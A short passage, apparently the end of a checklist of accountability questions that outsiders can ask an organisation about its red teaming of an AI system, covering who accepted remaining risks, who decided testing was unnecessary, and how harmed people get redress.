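7. Who accepted the remaining risks, and when does that acceptance expire?
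8. If the organisation says it did not have to test, who decided that, and where is the written reason?
9. How can someone whom the system has already harmed get a correction or compensation, even without a formal decision to appeal against?

An organisation that did the red teaming should be able to answer most of these questions from its existing records within a few days. If it can produce only a certificate or a success rate, an outsider should treat that step as unproven.
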